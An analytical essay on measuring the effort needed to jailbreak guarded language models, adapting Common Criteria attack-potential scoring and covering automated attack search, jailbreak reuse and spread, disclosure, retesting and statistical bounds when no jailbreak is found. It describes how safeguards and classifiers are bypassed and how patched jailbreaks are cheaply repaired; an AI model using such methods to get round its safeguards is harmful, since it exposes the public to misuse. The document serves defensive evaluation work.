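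Boswell, the technical manager of a commercial laboratory, writes in *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (2012) that shared technical detail helps make ratings consistent. This detail also has to be maintained, because the group must keep reviewing old ratings as new attacks arrive. Boswell's slides still list consistency between countries, laboratories and evaluations as a challenge, and another list of challenges begins with "Repeatability, repeatability, repeatability".

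The smartcard rules that ENISA adopted help with some of the harder cases. An attacker who can only follow a detailed procedure and adjust its settings counts as proficient, not expert. The laboratory decides unclear cases itself, and it must rate the attack as an outsider would experience it, ignoring any shortcuts it developed in earlier evaluations. Jailbreak testers need that last rule too, because a team with years of private notes may need an hour for something that would take a newcomer a week.

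France has compared laboratories more directly. *Inter CESTI methodological and technical feedbacks on hardware devices evaluations* (2020) describes how ANSSI and the French laboratories all worked on the same device, and how the laboratories' methods and test plans were assessed along with their attacks. AI developers could similarly give several teams the same guarded model, keep it unchanged throughout the exercise, and compare the grades.

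Governments have not always trusted each other's results. In the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), countries that recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates agreed to develop shared requirements for each type of product, to make results more repeatable and comparable. Where there were no shared requirements, they would recognize certificates only up to EAL2, the second lowest of seven assurance levels, although two countries objected to that limit. Common Criteria was 16 years old by then, so a common method had evidently not been enough to secure that trust.

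In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German laboratory, objected to the plan. He thought products differ too much for any checklist, and compared evaluators to judges, who can reach different verdicts on the same case. On this view, the important thing is a written rationale that others can follow and challenge. That seems right for jailbreaks too, but a rationale only makes disagreements easier to resolve. Readers comparing two published grades still need them to mean the same thing.

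### What is known about disagreement

Complaints about inconsistent effort ratings are easier to find than measurements of the inconsistency. Some of the best evidence comes from the car industry, which uses a version of the Common Criteria points table. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) rated four physical attacks on car electronics, varying whether the attacker had to work out the attack or could follow published instructions, and whether the attacker owned the car or had to reach someone else's unnoticed.

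Three of the four attacks changed rating even though the hardware stayed the same, and one received all four possible ratings, from very low to high feasibility. Published instructions changed the total by up to 16 points and the attacker's access changed it by up to 10, while the bands for high, medium and low feasibility are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide. The same two researchers did all the scoring, so these differences don't reflect disagreement between raters, but two raters who assumed different attackers without saying so would disagree just as much.

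In practice, analysts do seem to grade attacker effort inconsistently. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a car parts supplier's difficulties in getting realistic and consistent ratings. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues found that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. For jailbreaks, this factor covers accounts, rate limits and bans, and it would probably be hard to rate consistently there too.

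Experts don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, often because they followed different clinical frameworks. The study didn't measure attacker effort, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that experienced graders could disagree about how much effort a jailbreak took unless they first agreed on how to grade it.

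Two laboratories can also agree on how to grade attacks and still publish different results because they found different attacks, and no points table can correct for that. Azouaoui and colleagues discuss a protected encryption program from ANSSI. An early assessment found no leak of secret data in 100,000 measurements, but researchers who used full knowledge of the design later came close to recovering the key with fewer than 2,000 measurements.

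Azouaoui and colleagues also point out that nobody has scientifically justified the contents of the JHAS list, so it may not include the best attack. They suggest starting with an attacker who has every advantage, then estimating how much harder the attack gets as each advantage is removed. Testers can agree more closely on what "every advantage" means than on who the best realistic attacker is, which is partly a matter of opinion. A team testing jailbreak defenses could first attack with access to the classifiers' code and scores, then repeat the attack without them.

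### Adding points for unlike factors

Suppose an expert could find a jailbreak in a week and a layman could find the same jailbreak in six months. On the general points table, the expert's route scores 7 and the layman's scores 17. The correct score is 7 because the easiest route is supposed to count, but a laboratory that had only the layman's result might report 17.

Small disagreements between evaluators can also change an attack's band, so a score of 12 is less precise than it looks. The Enhanced-Basic band covers totals from 10 to 13. If one evaluator rates an attacker as proficient and another says expert, their totals differ by 3, which is enough to push three of those four totals into the next band.

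*PSP Framework* (2023) criticizes the car industry's table because its fixed weights can give misleading results for car networks. But fixed weights help raters agree even when the weights are wrong, and if each company chose its own, nobody could compare the totals.

Testers can avoid some of this by measuring what goes into an attack. *RMF* (2024), a framework for attacks on machine learning models, measures effort as attack time, computing resources and the number of steps. It then combines these into a single score, which brings back the problem of how to weight them.

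Comparing attacks factor by factor needs no weights. If one jailbreak takes less time than another and needs no more skill, knowledge, access or equipment, it is easier under any sensible points table. Breier and Hou use this kind of comparison to find cases where a simple attack makes a sophisticated one irrelevant. The comparison can't show which jailbreak is easier when one is quicker but needs more skill, and it is more honest to leave such pairs unranked.

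### Ratings for software that keeps changing

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, has an expert group working on how to rate software attacks. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, the group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), lists several places where the smartcard method fits badly. The method concentrates on physical attacks against cards that are hard to update, whereas connected devices get regular patches and remote attacks on them matter much more. Counting how many samples an attacker needs makes sense when physical attacks destroy cards, but it means little for a remote attack. Evaluators use the method anyway because few accepted alternatives exist.

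Language models have most of the same features. Attackers reach them remotely. Developers can change a classifier at any time, so an effort grade applies only to the version tested.

O'Donoghue adds that the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. For example, a published attack on the secure area of certain phone chips combined four vulnerabilities. Each would score only 6 to 8 points for identification, so adding them gives 24 to 32. But ENISA's rules score the whole attack path once, so the same expert and equipment count once and only the time increases. This gives roughly 9 to 11 points on the smartcard table, only about 3 more than for one vulnerability, even though O'Donoghue describes successful remote attacks of this type as rare.

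When a jailbreak has to get past an input classifier, the model's own refusals and an output classifier, it is reasonable to score the whole path once, since one skilled person can do all the steps, but only if the recorded time includes dead ends. O'Donoghue notes that most vulnerabilities are not exploitable. If testers count only the hours spent on the steps that worked, they will make a difficult path look easy.

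A Polish laboratory has tried to justify a software rating in detail. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, needed to show that their tests of a program for authorizing electronic signatures were demanding enough for VAN.5. They found no commonly recognized catalog of attacks on software, so they borrowed the factors from France's lighter certification scheme and wrote down a reason for each score:

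| Factor | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | More than a month, with two types of software to investigate |
| Expertise | 8 | Multiple experts, who had to develop complex software |
| Knowledge | 11 | Review of the source code |
| Access | 1 | An ordinary user's access was enough |
| Equipment | 2 | Specialized software |
| Total | 29 | Above the threshold of 25 |

They then checked the result against CVSS, which rated the attack's complexity as "high". This is a weak check, because CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity. The written reasons are more useful because they show that 11 of the 29 points depend on the source code being secret, so the total would fall to 18 if the code leaked. They also make it easy to ask whether an outsider would need the code at all. That question matters because the laboratory benefited from a high total, which it was using to show that its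 own tests were hard enough.

### What expertise means for a jailbreak

O'Donoghue divides expertise in software attacks into general skill with techniques and tools, and experience with the particular type of product. Jailbreaks involve a third kind of expertise, knowledge of the harmful subject, which an attacker may need to ask a detailed question and to check the answer.

Software can now supply some of the expertise an attacker needs. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used a program to choose among 70 known jailbreaks and a language model to supply technical knowledge for the requests. Success rates reached 97% on average across 15 open models. This suggests that a novice could get an answer without jailbreaking skill or technical knowledge. But no human novices took part, and another model judged the answers, so the results don't show whether a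 novice could use an answer or spot its mistakes.

Evidence about how attackers differ is incomplete. Nasr and colleagues' competition and FAR.AI's expert search both suggest that skill matters, and AISI expects novices to take far longer than its own experts. But none of this shows how to convert seven expert hours into novice hours.

Testers could help by publishing each person's time and background. Suppose five people with similar experience attack a safeguard. Three succeed after 2, 9 and 30 hours, and two give up after 40. The median time across all five is 30 hours, but the average for those who succeeded is under 14 because it leaves out the failures. The grade is based on the easiest attack, which here took 2 hours. That figure depends on how many people tried, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody fast or lucky.

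### When an AI system does the attacking

AI agents can now invent attack methods that work better than the ones people have published. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave an agent a library of more than 30 earlier methods and let it run experiments under a fixed computing budget. Against an open safety classifier from OpenAI, the best earlier method succeeded on 48% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Two separate runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

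These attacks required full access to the target's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models. An attack also counted as successful if it fooled the classifier, even if it didn't produce a useful answer. Even so, the usual factors seem hard to apply to this work, because the agent did what an expert would otherwise have done, and the number of hours depends partly on how many machines the attacker rents.

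Effort could instead be graded as a budget for a named attacking system, such as a particular model with $500 of computing, but the grade would need to specify which earlier attack methods the system starts with. *Claudini* also tested agents that started with only one earlier method and an internet connection, instead of the full library of methods. Both the library and the choice of agent made a large difference. On a training task scored by how far the attack was from forcing a chosen output (lower is better), Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 without it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03.

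The budget also has to include the work of inventing the attack. Each run against the classifier tried 100 methods with about 10^15 computing operations apiece, or 10^17 in total. A single attack in the final test could use up to 3 × 10^17. By this count, inventing the method took less computation than using it once, but the count leaves out the computation Claude needed to invent it. Testers should report the attacker's and the target's computing separately, along with the agent's tools, the number of runs and any human help.

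Time still matters where the developer limits how fast an attacker can work. A faster computer can't get round a limit on messages per hour, although more accounts might. Human expertise still matters for setting up the attacking system and using the answers. For the search itself, naming the system and its budget is probably more informative than giving a number of weeks and a level of skill. O'Donoghue's slides list agentic AI as a "new topic" under time, without proposing any points for it.

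An automated attacker could make grades more consistent, because two laboratories can run the same system on the same target. The two *Claudini* runs produced very different methods but similar success rates. But developers could train their defenses against whichever system became standard, so it would have to be replaced regularly and used alongside human attackers.

### Who assigns the grade

Developers have the most access to their own safeguards, but they also have a reason to stop looking for jailbreaks early. If they grade attacker effort too, they can make a safeguard look harder to break by describing a lucky amateur as an expert. Paid contractors have less at stake in any one product, but they may want another contract, and the developer may control how long they work and what they can publish.

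Independent groups have more freedom to publish, and a cheap, dramatic break gets them attention. FAR.AI's announcement, for example, overstated what $58 bought. Groups that test models before release also depend on developers for access, which could lead them to make breaks look harder than they are.

Companies usually pay the accredited laboratories that evaluate them, but somebody checks the laboratories' work. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec explain that under the EU scheme, a laboratory must be accredited, and for the "high" assurance level a national authority must also confirm its abilities. Companies still have some influence on the scale, since card makers belong to JHAS. GlobalPlatform lets each member company send up to two experts to its group, but treats the group's work as guidance that assessors must apply independently.

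None of these arrangements removes the conflict of interest, so it would help to separate finding a jailbreak from grading it. Two graders from different organizations could score the same attack record without seeing each other's answers. This would take much less work than repeating the attack, and publishing both scores would start to provide the missing data on how often graders agree.

### What testers can count and what they have to judge

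Much of what goes into an effort grade is a matter of record. The judgment comes in when somebody uses that record to estimate what a different attacker would need:

| Factor | What testers can record | What graders have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours for each person, including failures and dead ends | How long an attacker without the testers' advantages would take |
| Expertise | Number of people, and their experience with models and with the harmful subject | The least skill that would have been enough |
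| Knowledge | Documents, code and feedback the testers received | Whether the attack needed them, and whether an outsider could get them |
| Access | Queries, accounts, bans and dates | Whether the developer would have noticed a real attacker sooner |
| Equipment and AI help | Named systems, computing used, and money spent at stated prices | Whether the intended attacker could obtain the same help |

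Recording the facts still requires a few conventions, such as whether the clock starts when a tester first reads about the safeguard or first sends it a message. These are much easier to agree on than how many points to assign for expertise. Where graders disagree, a range such as "Basic to Enhanced-Basic" is more accurate than a rating halfway between theirs, and readers who can see the testers' hours and backgrounds can make their own estimate.

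## Does discovery cost matter once a jailbreak can be copied?

Hours, dollars and points measure the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person publishes it, everyone else can skip the effort. Anthropic argues that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 "very costly and high-effort to produce", which is a real obstacle if every attacker has to start from nothing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key. On that view, even if a jailbreak takes months to find, that difficulty no longer protects anyone once copies circulate.

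Both sides can cite *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). It found that real users' jailbreak attempts are no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, so most people probably wouldn't find a difficult jailbreak on their own. But it warns that if researchers publish a complex new jailbreak, it could spread rapidly.

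### Scoring the finder and the copier

Smartcard evaluators score identification and exploitation separately, and assume that whoever repeats an attack has the finder's instructions. The table applies the smartcard points given earlier, from the Joint Interpretation Library, to an invented fake finger and to the specialist team's jailbreak from the earlier example:

| Factor | Finger, first time | Finger, next victim | Jailbreak, first time | Jailbreak, next user |
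|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A few days: 2 | Half a day: 3 | Two months: 5 | Minutes: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 | Multiple experts: 7 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Access | One scanner: 0 | One scanner: 0 | 40 accounts: 2 | One account: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Specialized: 3 | Standard: 2 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 19 | 2 |

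For everyone after the first attacker, the jailbreak is much easier than the finger, at 2 points compared with 7. But adding the phases gives 21 for the jailbreak and 12 for the finger, which makes the jailbreak look much harder. On the smartcard scale, 21 points would count as resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers.

How long the secret stays useful also matters. The Joint Interpretation Library contrasts a card that has its own keys and is deactivated by the issuer within days of a reported loss with a card whose keys work across the whole system. A week-long attack on the individual keys is useless, but an attack on the shared keys may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. An unpatched universal jailbreak is like the shared keys, so it may be worth finding even if the search is long.

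### A jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find

Suppose a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and $1 to reuse. If the users split the bill equally,

cost per user = $50,000 ÷ number of users + $1

Now suppose the users arrive evenly over 300 days, except that a lone user acts at once, and the developer blocks the jailbreak after 30 days:

| People who want to use it | Cost each with no patch | Users before the patch | Cost each with the patch |
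|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,001 | 1 | $50,001 |
| 100 | $501 | 10 | $5,001 |
| 10,000 | $6 | 1,000 | $51 |

The patch doesn't affect the lone user, but it stops 90% of the others. If the finder gives the jailbreak away, the patch reduces the number of later users, but each one still pays only $1.

The cost per user also depends on how easily attackers can get around each patch. If they had to find a new $50,000 jailbreak every 30 days, supplying all 10,000 users would take ten jailbreaks and cost $51 per user, including $1 for reuse. If they could repair the old one for $500 after each patch, one discovery and nine repairs would cost $54,500, or about $6.45 per user with reuse, compared with $6 if there were no patches.

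Account bans add a cost for everyone who uses the jailbreak. If each use leads to a ban and a replacement account costs $20, 10,000 uses add $200,000, four times the cost of finding the jailbreak. For a lone attacker who uses it once, the ban adds only $20 to the $50,000 already spent.

### How long public jailbreaks last

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has some of the most detailed data on copying. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, sorted into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, with an average of two accounts sharing each one over 42 days. The large families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Jailbreaks reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a developer that watched those platforms would often have had some warning.

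These durations measure how long people kept sharing a family of prompts, which may differ from how long the prompts worked. Families still being shared when the collection ended would also have lasted longer than the data show.

Some people who found jailbreaks tried to prevent others from copying them. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it publicly in case developers noticed. Secrecy limits how many people use a jailbreak, but it can also keep the jailbreak working for longer. Platforms can limit copying too. In December, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned its forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks.

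Patches worked in 2023, but attackers could often get around them cheaply. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November of that year, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still succeeded 48% of the time, and 86% after the researchers changed a tenth of the words. The $500 repair was therefore probably a more realistic assumption at that time than the $50,000 replacement.

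Developers can make it harder for attackers to repair a blocked jailbreak by also blocking variations of it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defenses that start from a few observed jailbreaks, generate many similar ones and learn to block the whole class. Generating more variations generally improved the defenses.

A detector can also get worse over time even if it stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a month of public jailbreaks and harmless messages from 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as the jailbreaks changed. In a test with a stricter limit on false alarms, retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. Regular updates could keep up with gradual changes, but the researchers assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. They also expect this kind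 of retraining to fail against completely new jailbreaks.

### Transfer to other models

Jailbreaks written for one model often work on others. The most effective of Shen and colleagues' ChatGPT prompts succeeded 91–97% of the time on three models from other developers. Those models also answered 48–60% of the questions without any jailbreak, so the prompts account for only part of that success.

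In a more worrying case, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it, unchanged, on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model refused every direct request in their tests but complied every time with the jailbreak, which took an attacker about 15 minutes to use. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so it cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

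Newer models tend to resist old jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they were generally less successful on newer models, most clearly within the same family. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that whether a jailbreak transfers to another model depends on how strong it is on the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Testers should therefore start with jailbreaks that worked on a model's predecessor or a close relative.

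### Reporting a jailbreak without spreading it

Publishing a flaw can attract many attackers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 software flaws that attackers were already using in secret. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of the damage in software comes during the "patch gap", when a fix exists but many people haven't installed it. A company that hosts its own model can update it for everyone at once, but if the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, those models stay exposed until their companies fix them.

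Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, argued in August 2026 that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere suitable to report them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required finders to be accepted into a program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. It wasn't clear whether the agreements let a finder warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced chemical weapons instructions and received only an automated reply.

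A finder who gets no response may publish the jailbreak or sell it. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, but someone who had spent $50,000 finding one would lose money by reporting it. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This would keep some cheap jailbreaks from novices, but it would also give people a reason to produce more of them.

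Developers have responded differently to calls for better reporting. Google says disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and the *Rapid Response* results support this. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic announced its fix for Amazon's technique 18 days after the export controls took effect, but few reports will put that much pressure on a developer.

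Anthropic is stricter about deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to have a flaw fixed within seven days if attackers are already using it, and to escalate to an outside coordinator if the software's maintainers don't respond within 15 days. By contrast, participants in its weapons-related jailbreak program can't disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. Some extra secrecy is reasonable because a jailbreak may still work on other models, including downloaded copies that nobody can fix. That justifies withholding the exact prompt, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

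Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and publish how long each took to fix its model. Testers could then replace the 30 days assumed in the example with real repair times. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it still depends on companies choosing to respond.

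### A result describes one version on one day

Common Criteria certificates cover a particular version of a product. Under Common Criteria's *Certificate Validity* (2021), a certificate normally stays on the main list for up to five years, then moves to an archive and no longer counts as valid. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out three ways to keep the assurance current:

- Maintenance covers minor changes. The company writes a report, which becomes an addendum to the original certificate.
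- Re-evaluation covers major changes. A laboratory tests the new version, which gets a new certificate, as Corsec's *Certification Maintenance* explains.
- Re-assessment checks whether a certified product still resists attack. In Japan, according to the country's certification body, IPA, a good result normally extends the certificate for five years, and a company can apply any number of times.

PSA Certified, a separate scheme for chips and connected devices, sets no expiry date for its certificates but tells readers to trust them less as they age.

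Five years would be far too long for a jailbreak result to remain valid. FAR.AI announced on July 29, 2026 that it had found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, and five days later Gleave and Barton-Cooper cited one that had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Safeguards can also change while the product keeps its name. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifiers after launch to let through many more harmless requests, so a launch-day result for biology no longer applies.

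Several events should therefore trigger a new test:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, a classifier or the policy behind it | Jailbreaks and false refusals in the affected domains |
| The developer blocks a reported jailbreak | That jailbreak, close variations and false refusals |
| Somebody publishes a jailbreak for this model, its predecessor or a similar model | The published version, then adapted versions |
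| A much stronger attacking model or tool becomes available | An automated search using it |
| The product gains new tools or accepts new kinds of input | Attacks through the new routes |
| Three months pass without any of these events | Earlier attacks and any new public ones |

The three-month interval is a judgment call, since no study has established the right one. A developer that retrains its classifiers every week can't repeat the full test each time, but it could borrow the distinction between minor and major changes. Routine retraining would get a short automated check and a dated note, while a new model or a deliberately looser classifier would get the full test.

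A public jailbreak claim should prompt a quick check even if the developer disputes it. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### When each cost matters more

Published times sometimes mix the time needed to develop an attack with the time needed to reuse one. In Davies's comparison, AISI spent ten minutes reusing a public attack on the first model, while its seven hours on the second included developing a new one. If someone published the new attack, breaking the second model might also take ten minutes until its developer blocked the attack.

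Testers should therefore report discovery cost and reuse cost separately, along with how hard it is to get a jailbreak working again after a patch, if they know. Discovery cost matters more when a single success could be disastrous and the attackers would have to find their own jailbreak, for example if a well-funded group wanted help with a weapon. It also matters more when the developer patches quickly and each patch is hard to get round.

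The effort needed to reuse a jailbreak matters more for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, and for people who could never find a jailbreak themselves. It matters most for models that anyone can download, because a published jailbreak will keep working on existing copies however hard it was to find.

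## What a test that finds no jailbreak shows

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to find or reuse a jailbreak only after somebody has found one. Some large tests of the best-defended models now find none. FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 3,000 hours of outside attacks produced none for Anthropic's classifier prototype. How much such a result rules out depends on how many attacks the testers tried and how they chose them.

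### The 3/n rule

Suppose every attack in a test has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attacks are independent. The probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 attacks and a success rate of 0.3%, that is about 5%, and a higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the rate. If n is more than about 30, a good approximation is

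95% upper bound after no successes ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A bound of 0.3% may not be very reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5%, a tester would need to see about 58,000 attempts in a row fail.

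Testers can also overstate n. If they try 100 requests ten times each, and each request gets nearly the same result every time, the evidence is closer to 100 independent trials than to 1,000, and the bound is about 3%.

The bound also depends on the judge, because a jailbreak the judge misses is counted as a failed attack. If the judge catches only a share h of the real successes, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × h). FAR.AI's evaluator missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, which would raise a bound of 0.3% on single attempts to about 0.39%. But Timm and colleagues could measure that miss rate only on models that were jailbroken. Their 600 hand-labeled responses included 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Labelers first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks that the evaluator had missed, but a blind second review reclassified all five as failed attacks. That left no true jailbreaks from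 either model, so the evaluator's miss rate on well-defended models is unknown.

### Attackers don't sample at random

The 3/n rule applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Testers cannot sample future attacks the way a pollster samples voters from a register, because no list of future attacks exists.

Biometric testers reached this conclusion early. Czajka and Bowyer (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, review the reasons given in the 2017 edition of the ISO standard for treating spoofing tests differently from ordinary accuracy tests. One is that testers can't collect a representative sample of even a single type of fake, because an attacker can prepare it in many ways. Another is that results depend on the tester's skill, since a poor fake presented by a skilled tester may work better than a good one presented by a novice.

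Czajka and Bowyer also describe some perfect scores that probably reflected easy tests. In a 2014 competition to detect printed irises, the best program caught every fake. They point out that entrants could see their results on part of the test set after each submission, and that the organizers did not report checking whether a commercial system would have accepted the fakes. They also recommended retiring one set of images from a 2015 contest as a benchmark because the winner had classified it perfectly. In a 2017 contest that included unfamiliar fakes, the winning program accepted 14.71% of them on average, and almost 30% in the hardest set.

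The 2017 standard partly addressed the problem by recommending that testers count a type of fake as successful if even one attempt got through. A run of failures is much less conclusive. For example, iBeta's Level 1 test allows no successes in up to 150 attempts with each type of fake. Even if the attempts were fully independent, a scanner that passed could still accept 2% of attempts with that type of fake.

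The one-success rule suits jailbreaks when attackers can easily retry, since a technique that works once in a thousand attempts is still useful to them. The rule is harsher on a safeguard that bans accounts after a few tries. Because a judge's false alarms add up over many attempts, a person should check any single success before it counts.

### How FAR.AI got from zero finds to $14,200

FAR.AI's announcement puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,000. Timm and colleagues give the figure as $14,200, and derive it by adapting the cost formula they used for the models that broke:

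1. For each combination of techniques, they estimate the chance that it would pass both the quick screen and the full check. They add up these chances over all the combinations tested.
2. Dividing the number of combinations by that sum gives the number an attacker would expect to examine before finding a universal jailbreak.
3. With no universal jailbreaks, the sum is close to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. They therefore replace the sum with 3, from the 3/n rule. For 1,000 random combinations, the attacker would expect to examine at least 333.
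4. They multiply by the number of tries per combination and the price per try to get dollars.

The published bound is the same for both models in all five domains, for biology in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for both the "smart" attacker, who drops bad combinations after eight tries, and the "blind" one, who makes 103 tries on each. The formula shouldn't give the same answer in all of these cases. The random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 tries, or at most about nine cents each. At that price, 333 combinations would cost the smart attacker about $240 and the blind attacker about $3,100, before any allowance for duplicates or for combinations that pass the screen. The $14,200 bound therefore looks like a single ceiling applied to every empty cell in the table rather than a price worked out for each model.

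Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong, because the formula gives an average, and about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending no more than a tenth of that average.

The bound, like the prices for the weaker models, assumes an attacker who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's toolkit and doesn't adapt them. FAR.AI would count a technique that worked on 70% of a domain's requests as a failure, and it didn't test the models as agents carrying out long tasks.

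Timm and colleagues varied the settings of the screen, and the bound stayed between $12,500 and $14,200. The bound is therefore stable for this kind of attacker, but none of the variations changed the kind of attack. The test could also have missed many jailbreaks within the toolkit, which allows more than 100 million combinations. If the draws were uniform, a universal share of just under 0.3% would leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks that the test didn't find.

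The zeros are still informative because the same combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models, which shows that the test can detect this type of weakness. The team also screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than a high one. The expert's 500 choices failed too, although they had been far more successful than random ones against Grok and Gemini. Anyone who wants a universal jailbreak for these two models will probably need something better than random combinations of public techniques.

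A test that finds no jailbreak in two models can also miss differences between them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* tested both models with jailbreaks the company had already cataloged, and 91 worked on Opus 4.8 but only 11 on Fable 5. The catalog probably includes many jailbreaks that are far from universal, which makes it better for distinguishing between two strong models.

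### Jailbreaks found in the same models

The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator reportedly claimed in July 2026 to have a technique that worked on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a claim is weak evidence until an independent tester has reproduced the result on a stated set of requests. Pliny also made the June claim about Fable 5 that SecurityWeek reported, which was disputed partly over what counts as a jailbreak. Willison (2026), an AI blog, noted that month that Anthropic still maintained nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

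The evidence for GPT-5.6 is firmer. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI acted on the ones AISI reported. Forkast, a trade publication, also reports AISI's finding.

These results don't contradict FAR.AI's. Skilled jailbreakers adapt their attacks, which FAR.AI's static test did not do. AISI tested versions from before the launch, while FAR.AI tested the released model in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had responded to AISI's reports. The two also define "universal" differently. Pliny's claim and FAR.AI's zero could both be correct, because FAR.AI's sample could not include techniques outside the toolkit or ones developed against the live models.

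### Hours without a break

Bounties and red-teaming programs often report hours instead of attempts. If testers found jailbreaks at a constant rate, the 3/n rule would apply to hours too. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours would then mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one per 1,000 hours. But the rate depends on who does the testing and how the hours are divided among them. A group whose members averaged 16 hours each, as Anthropic's did, would probably miss a jailbreak that takes one skilled person 100 hours of continuous work.

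Computing hours are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for 80 years. An automated search may spend much of that time on variations of the same idea. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks before launch.

The rules of a bounty also affect what it means when nobody wins. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, which covered only the Codex desktop app. People with relevant experience could apply, and those accepted had about three months to find a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would get $25,000, with smaller awards for partial success.

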